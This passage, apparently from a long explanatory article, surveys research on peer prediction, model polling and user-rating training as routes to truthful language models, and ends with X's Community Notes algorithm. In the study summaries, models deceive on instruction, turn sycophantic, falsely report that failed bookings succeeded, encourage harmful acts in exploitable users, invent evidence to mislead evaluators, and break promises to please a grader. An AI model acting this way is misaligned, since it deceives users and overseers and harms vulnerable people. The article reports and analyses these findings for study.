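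If the models share a prior, honest answers form an equilibrium that gives them at least as high a score as any other. Qiu and colleagues also proved that a large, diverse pool makes honesty approximately optimal when priors differ. By their formula, about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts would be enough, on a yes-or-no question, to be 95% sure that nobody could gain more than 0.1 points by lying. This assumes that no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and that no two models' probabilities for the same answer differ by more than that factor. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the guarantee doesn't cover its results.

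### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

The four participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Qiu and colleagues instructed one copy to answer deceptively. The expert was about sixty times smaller, with 135 million parameters. They used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

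Researchers first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's direct verdicts on the answers restored less, even when the judge had 7B parameters.

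The same training barely changed Llama models that hadn't been taught to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can recover knowledge a model already has, but not that it can teach a model anything new. Three of the four participants were also honest, so good answers were plentiful.

### Why weak experts caught strong liars

In a second test, the participants were honest and deceptive copies of the same model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. The experts had 0.135 to 7 billion parameters. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

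Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror hearing an informant. A capable juror can largely work out the case alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on it, so an honest informant helps a great deal, a dishonest one does a lot of damage, and the gap between their scores widens. The pattern also appeared with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF rather than from instructions.

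Other results from the same study are less consistent. When an honest copy was compared with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The best result came from a 7B expert with 1.5B participants, not from a weak expert with stronger participants. For individual answers, scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert, compared with 0.24 for a 7B judge. Not every small model will work as the expert, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on a few questions with known answers.

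The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with less accurate answers.

### When half the group deceives

The theorems cover a single participant who considers lying while the rest are honest. Qiu and colleagues also ran groups of four in which one, two or three participants were deceptive. With a 7B expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 0.36B expert, the honest participants still scored better against one or two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three.

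With the smaller expert, too, participants had a reason to stay honest, because one that switched to deception on its own would on average have lowered its score, whatever the mix. But each model wrote its answer separately, so these tests don't cover models that agree on a lie in advance. The slides suggest making the pool larger and more diverse, possibly by adding human reasoners, but only as a heuristic, not a robust solution. They suggest the same remedy for information that only one participant has, because revealing it earns nothing if nobody else's answer reflects it.

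### The Bayesian truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each training prompt contained a true-or-false question and the user's opinion. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 responses, each giving an answer and predicting the percentage of people who would say "true". These responses served as the crowd. The reward favored answers that were more common among them than predicted, so it needed no answer key.

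Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true, and 40 of the 64 responses agree. The other 24, or 37.5%, answer "false". If the predicted share for "false" was only 25%, that answer earns the higher reward despite being outnumbered. Training then makes the model more likely to answer "false" under this kind of pressure.

The main test used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 100 new questions, each asked with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points. Training with a reward based on the correct answers cut the changes to 5%, so the label-free reward did about as well.

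The researchers then removed parts of the formula and tried related payment rules. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian truth serum | −19.0 | +13.0 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11.0 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29.0 |
| Robust BTS | +11.3 | −13.0 |
| Randomized robust BTS | +0.2 | −5.0 |
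| Peer truth serum | −15.0 | +14.0 |

With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model ended up giving nearly everything the same answer. Both forms of robust BTS failed, although they have the stronger guarantee for small groups. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the successful rules work because they give a larger reward for a rarer answer, whereas robust BTS rewards agreeing with a peer even when both follow the user. But robust BTS scores each response against only two others, so it may have failed only because its reward was noisier. It is also unclear why the prediction score alone succeeded, because that score doesn't depend on the answer.

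The effect did not carry over well to other models. In the same true-or-false test, three of the five models barely changed. A fourth, Phi-3, improved, but later in training it began giving only one answer, and the researchers used the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand. The results were better in five-turn conversations, where all five models held their positions longer, three of them significantly longer. The researchers ran each configuration only once. Training took about 80 times as much computation as two methods that use labels, the better of which cut changed answers to 1%.

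This reward moves a model toward the answer it would give if the user had expressed no opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if that answer is wrong, the reward will preserve the error.

### Models that judge another model's answers

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three 7B models judge whether another model's answers were correct. They scored the judges with Kong's determinant rule, which rewards two raters for giving matching verdicts that vary with the task. Over ten rounds, each judge shifted its probabilities toward the verdicts that scored higher, without any change to the underlying model. The majority verdict then selected the answer.

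On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this method reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the best of four simpler methods. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 22.5%, compared with 18.1%. Both GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options.

Much of the gain on MMLU came from weak judges catching up with a strong one. The three judges began at 62.7%, 46.2% and 42.4%, and all finished between 68% and 69%. The best judge also gained more than five points, so copying its verdicts cannot explain the whole gain. On an easier set of science questions, the best judge rose only from 82.9% to 85.0%.

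The proof that the mechanism rewards honesty assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because the judges run separately. But separately run models may still have learned the same mistake from the same training text.

### Polling models that make the same mistakes

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested how much polling improves accuracy without payments or retraining. They asked five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, each question 25 times. The models also stated their confidence and predicted how many language models would say yes. The researchers compared majority votes, votes weighted by confidence, and the surprisingly popular answer. No method was consistently more accurate than a single response, despite using 25 times the computation.

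The table averages the published accuracy figures for the individual models. Four models took the common-sense test and five took the others.

| Questions | Single response | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (35) | 19.7% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Factual, BoolQ (100) | 72.0% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Common sense (100) | 63.7% | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| Forecasts of later events (100) | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

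The surprisingly popular answer helped slightly on the factual questions and nowhere else. The large drop on common sense may be partly due to how the researchers counted answers. A drop that large is possible only if the responses were almost evenly split on many questions, but the winning answer changed on just 1.5% of the common-sense questions when the researchers made the responses more random.

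Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled all five models and chose the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer. This method got 80% of the 35 expert questions right but did no better than chance on the other sets. Reversing an ordinary majority vote would have worked about as well on the expert questions, because the models were wrong about four times in five on them.

The method needs a minority who know the truth and expect to be outvoted. Repeated responses from one model all draw on the same knowledge, so they are unlikely to contain such a minority, and combining the five models didn't reliably create one. Goel (2023) reported more encouraging results in an earlier study, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*. Choosing answers that were surprisingly likely under a single model raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which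 tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Accuracy improved in most but not all question categories. Goel scored the text of candidate answers instead of asking models to predict a vote, so the two studies tested different versions of the idea.

Models' answers can be correlated for reasons other than shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. On mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

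Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues also examined repeated responses from each of five open models, and found that a stable preference for particular wrong answers to each question explained nearly all the agreement behind wrong majority votes. Taking more samples from such a model mostly reveals the same preference.

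### When a panel of models beats a trained verifier

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about agreement between different models. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of models from different developers then solved the same problem without seeing those solutions or each other's work, and Liu selected the answer that most of the panel gave. Liu compared this method with others, including process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method selected a correct answer.

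| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 12 solutions | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Best process reward model | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| Reward model for final answers | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Panel of different models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Best possible selection | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The panel matched or beat every trained model on all four sets. On MATH-500, its lead over the best process reward model was statistically significant, but its lead over the reward model for final answers was not. On GPQA, its lead over the best process reward model could also be due to chance. Each AIME competition set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

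The panel's advantage may come partly from its models being better at solving the problems. When Liu had a four-model panel answer the 2024 AIME problems directly, it got 70% right, while the original 12 solutions included a correct one for only 56.7% of the problems. However, different models beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on that set even when Liu matched them for accuracy.

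Liu attributes this to less correlated errors. The correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the earlier formula for the effective number of raters, 32 samples from one model are equivalent to 1.45 independent ones. Four models from different families are equivalent to 1.66, which is an improvement but still far fewer than four independent opinions.

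Liu also derived a formula for how often the whole panel gives the same wrong answer, an error that no vote can detect. The formula multiplies the probability that every model is wrong by the probability that they all choose the same popular mistake. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 2.6% of questions, but a correlation of 0.47 raises this to 17.9%. If a wrong model picks the popular mistake half the time, all four pick it on 17.9% × 0.5⁴, or 1.1%, of questions.

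This helps reconcile Liu's results with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. A hard mathematics problem has many wrong answers, so models that get it wrong tend to give different answers, while those that get it right agree. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and all four models would give it on the full 17.9% of questions. Whether a chatbot's reply is faulty is also a yes-or-no question.

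The four models were unanimously wrong on none of the questions in either AIME set, 0.4% of those in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. When they agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from habits all the models had learned, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

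### A misconception that every participant shares

Peer prediction works only if the truth is a good guide to what others will say. It fails when the other models have all learned the same mistake, just as it fails when only two in ten raters know about warfarin.

Suppose nearly every model in a pool learned from articles that recommend ibuprofen for sore knees and never mention warfarin, but one learned that the two drugs interact. The expert in Qiu and colleagues' method predicts that 10% of models will warn against ibuprofen. That prediction rises to 30% after the expert reads a warning and falls to 7.8% after it reads an approval. If all the other models approve of ibuprofen, a warning scores ln(0.70/0.90), or −0.25, while an approval scores ln(0.922/0.90), or +0.02. A warning scores higher on average only if at least 17% of the other models also warn.

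Asking participants to predict each other's answers can help if at least one of them knows the truth. The puzzle about the rolling circle appeared on the SAT, the US college entrance exam, in 1982, and even the person who set it had the wrong answer. A participant who correctly answers four and predicts that others will answer three stands out from those who answer three and expect everyone to agree. But if all 64 responses in Mytsyk and colleagues' method give three as the answer and predict unanimity, every reward is zero and training changes nothing. The surprisingly popular rule also can't select an answer that nobody gives.

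Current models may be especially prone to this problem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging which answer was correct. Rewarding a model for predicting its peers could therefore strengthen an ability it already has without making it more truthful. This would fit the negative correlation that Qiu and colleagues found in general knowledge, although they suspect the method is weaker outside science and mathematics because models' priors differ.

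Adding people to the pool would help if some of them don't share the models' mistake. A pharmacist would recognize the danger of ibuprofen, but most of the ten raters in the original example would not. Developers also have to decide which answers to send to them. Liu's cheaper version starts with two models and calls in the other two only when the first two disagree, so mistakes the first two share go unchecked. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the later version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, suggests treating agreement between models as a possible sign that an answer needs checking. Random audits would have to include unanimous answers for the same reason. At the error rate Liu measured on MMLU-Pro, checking 100 unanimous answers would turn up about 30 mistakes.

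## What happens when a model is trained on its users' ratings

A popular chatbot has far more users than a developer could hire as raters, and they can rate an answer as soon as they read it. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to the training rewards for GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time. It withdrew the resulting update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

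### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

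OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

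A small change in how the rewards are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a warning against ibuprofen 0.2 points higher than an answer that recommends it, while users rate the recommendation 0.6 points higher. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the warning still scores 0.12 points higher overall. If they make up 30%, the recommendation scores 0.04 points higher.

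The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially thought that each may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. OpenAI didn't give the weight of the new reward in either of its two accounts, so the case doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI's standard tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching a fault that users enjoyed, because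 they relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

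### What a larger sample leaves in place

Random errors in ratings average out as the number of ratings grows, but a bias that raters share does not. Suppose the patient on warfarin writes that ibuprofen should be fine for the knee. One answer agrees and another warns against it. The warning deserves a rating 0.2 points higher, but people like being agreed with, which adds 0.3 points to their ratings of the agreeable answer. Individual ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. The agreeable answer then has the higher average 64% of the time with 25 ratings of each answer, and almost always with 10,000 ratings of each.

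People do seem to be biased toward sycophantic responses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version came away 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even one sycophantic conversation reduced people's willingness to make amends.

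Few users rate anything, and those who do may not be typical. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a live trial at Meta, where users of the company's chatbot gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a chat. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a language model, varying only the weight placed on this prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

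| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the most heavily trained version began ending conversations for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A medical chatbot trained this way might never ask what other drugs the patient takes.

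A million prompts produced about 1,000 hearts for the first version and 1,280 for the last, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But hearts alone, however many, cannot show that the answers were better. The reward model's predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in actual hearts across ten earlier models, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

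### How training enlarges a bias

A biased poll gives the wrong result once, but a model trained on biased ratings changes its answers to collect more of the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this process for a reward model that has learned from unlimited comparisons, so sampling error plays no part. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by

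e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the model at first agrees with the patient 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher than every warning, as in the example above. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.1β). With the same bias in the ratings, the model ends up agreeing 40% of the time if β is 10 and 83% if β is 30.

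Training can reduce sycophancy when the reward favors correcting the user. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from a growing number of candidates, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. A developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the prompts on which the model was becoming more sycophantic.

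Other biases can grow in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model can learn biases caused by shifts in the raters' state, and that training can then amplify them.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that endorse a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 points would keep agreement at 20%, and they prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the rest of the model's behavior as little as possible. But the developer has to detect agreement reliably and know that the patient's belief is false, and a developer who knew which beliefs were false in every prompt would have much less need for ratings.

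### Models that single out easy raters

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model would learn from users who reward bad behavior. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by language models. After each round, the new version talked to more users and collected more ratings.

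The conversations covered four situations. In one, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed without the user seeing it, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to hear that drug use or violence was acceptable. It also learned to play down the risks of harmful actions users were considering and to agree with extreme political views.

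The researchers then had only 2% of users in the therapy conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. A random audit could also miss the pattern, because a sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of these users.

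Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

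Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward these behaviors, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward them. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of exploitable raters without anyone pointing them out. A large pool of raters doesn't prevent this if the model can tell them apart, because it can give each rater the answer they will reward.

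### Evaluators paid to be right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid human evaluators more for correct judgments than for incorrect ones. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

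The researchers compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on earlier evaluators' judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

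| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

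Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF, so a few gullible people didn't cause the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

Given these figures, training can make a majority vote worse than a single evaluator at rejecting wrong answers. Suppose 11 evaluators err independently and every wrong answer is equally convincing. At the first row's error rate before training, a majority would approve 27% of wrong answers, fewer than a single evaluator would. At the rate after training, it would approve 85%, more than a single evaluator would.

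### Models that work out what the grader wants

A model can learn an answer that scores well without any beliefs about who is scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores them in training. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

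The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. The grader and the leadership needed opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that the developers wanted the same thing.

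Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, as training went on, models also sided more often with the grader over users or the company's leadership, though the trend was stronger on some sets than others.

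The experiment gives some reason to expect that a capable model could start to study the crowd if people replaced the automated grader, though it doesn't show that a model trained on thumbs ratings would think about how to win them. A model that studied the crowd might also behave differently when it believed nobody would rate the answer, in which case ratings would be a poor guide to its unrated work.

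### Later ratings and other raters

Waiting longer for a rating helps only if the user learns something in the meantime. Measures of long-term satisfaction can have the same bias as immediate ones. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, and Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta's chatbot a week or two later. Rewarding a model for keeping users could therefore also favor flattery.

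Telling people the outcome before they rate is more promising. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model playing the customer. One assistant was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met its needs. A false claim that a television had 8K resolution could raise the first kind of rating but would lower the second, because the customer would have discovered the truth.

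The researchers then had 200 people use the assistants and rate them from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether the item they had bought met their requirements.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, but the second scored more than a point higher in later ratings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture situations with complicated, long-term consequences.

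Rare harms are also hard to detect from average ratings. Suppose one in 50 patients who follow the ibuprofen advice has a serious bleed. If the other 49 give it five stars a month later and the injured patient gives it one, the average is 4.92. A simulated outcome could include the bleed, but only if the simulator accounts for the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin.

Some users never discover that a model's advice was wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude received more thumbs-up ratings than usual when they had the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Approval fell below the usual level when users had acted on the model's advice and regretted it, but not when they had acted on a false belief that they still held.

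A separate panel of raters removes some of these problems. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt the answer to that person's weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training on ratings from people who asked the questions makes models more sycophantic than training on independent raters' judgments, because people favor answers that confirm their mistakes.

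Strangers can be less indulgent than a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had voted that the poster behaved badly. On average, 11 language models told the poster in 51% of these cases that they were not at fault. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had no personal stake in the questions, and the models still misled them. Similarly, a panel with no stake in the patient's opinion may not know enough about warfarin to judge the answer.

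### Whether honest ratings would have been enough

A patient who gives the ibuprofen answer a thumbs-up honestly likes it, so paying for honesty wouldn't change the rating. Peer prediction might even reward the rating, because other patients would probably like the answer too. The Bayesian truth serum reduced sycophancy in some models, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the raters have.

Asking users whether an answer is correct would be better than asking whether they like it. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to judge correctness and paid them more for correct judgments. The payment scheme for judging programs was not a proper scoring rule, because it discouraged evaluators from admitting they were unsure, but it gave them no reason to approve a program they thought was wrong. The evaluators were trying to judge correctly, but the models had become better at convincing them.

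Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models were more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that a developer would gain more by changing what determines the reward than by making users' ratings more honest. If a pharmacist's audit determined the reward, the model would gain nothing extra by pleasing the patient, though it would still gain by misleading the pharmacist.

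## Community Notes: a crowd verdict published while the content is live

If users all enjoy flattery, a flattering answer can earn a high average rating no matter how many of them rate it. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone on X sees.

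People have written most of the notes since the program began in 2021, so its record is mainly about human writing. Language models have also written notes since September 2025, but human raters still decide whether the public sees them. Meta adopted X's published algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features.

### Support that viewpoint doesn't explain

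Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. It is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Ranking content by support that crosses a divide is called bridging-based ranking.

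The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, not from stated politics. In an example from Meta, Alex and Harshita find the same five notes about football helpful and Maria finds none of them helpful, so Maria probably sees football differently. If all three like a new note, Maria's support is surprising. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint scale on X closely follows politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

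The algorithm finds the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the quality term i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes support to viewpoint where possible. To appear on X, a note needs a quality term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks.

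Suppose two notes each get 100 ratings. The baseline and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater, and the two political sides have viewpoints of −1 and +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the left | 90, all helpful | 50, of which 35 helpful |
| Ratings from the right | 10, none helpful | 50, of which 35 helpful |
| Total helpful ratings | 90 | 70 |
| Quality term without penalties | 0.30 | 0.50 |
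| Quality term with penalties | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Note A's ratings average 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting 0.2 leaves a quality term of 0.30, no matter how many people on the left voted. Note B averages 0.7 on both sides, so its quality term is 0.50. The penalties lower both figures slightly, and only note B appears, although note A has 20 more helpful votes. Laprevotte points out that an extra vote from a like-minded supporter can lower a note's score, because the model may attribute more of the existing support to viewpoint.

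### Few notes appear, and most appear late

The penalty on the quality term also makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass. It has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that give no support. If a note has k ratings, and m is their average after subtracting the baseline, leniency and viewpoint terms, then

i_n = m × k / (k + 8.97).

A note with 100 ratings appears only if m reaches 0.44, while a note with ten ratings needs an m of 0.76, which requires nearly unanimous support. The higher threshold keeps X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated votes, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had failed only on the quality term. A third of them would have passed with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings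 from established raters after the first day.

X published 10.7% of the notes that people and models wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Meta has published only 6% of the notes proposed on its platforms. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a verdict either way on 11.5% of notes, and that some of the rest never received the five ratings needed to leave the undecided category.

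Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its published note, while *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) gives 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Either delay would be far too long for a check on a chatbot's answer, which the user reads immediately.

X could speed up some verdicts without collecting more ratings. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X had already published. The measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. The note must also still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. In a replay of X's data, this rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters to get less self-selected opinions. Of those raters' verdicts,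 85.8% were favorable for the extra notes, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published. But for notes that both methods published, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours, and the rule would make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published.

### Accuracy, spread and divisive topics

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known test of the notes' accuracy, which found that 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favorable subject because authoritative sources are easy to find. The figure also excludes misleading posts on which no note appeared, so it doesn't measure how much misinformation the program misses.

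Published notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with estimates of how they would have spread without them, and found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts.

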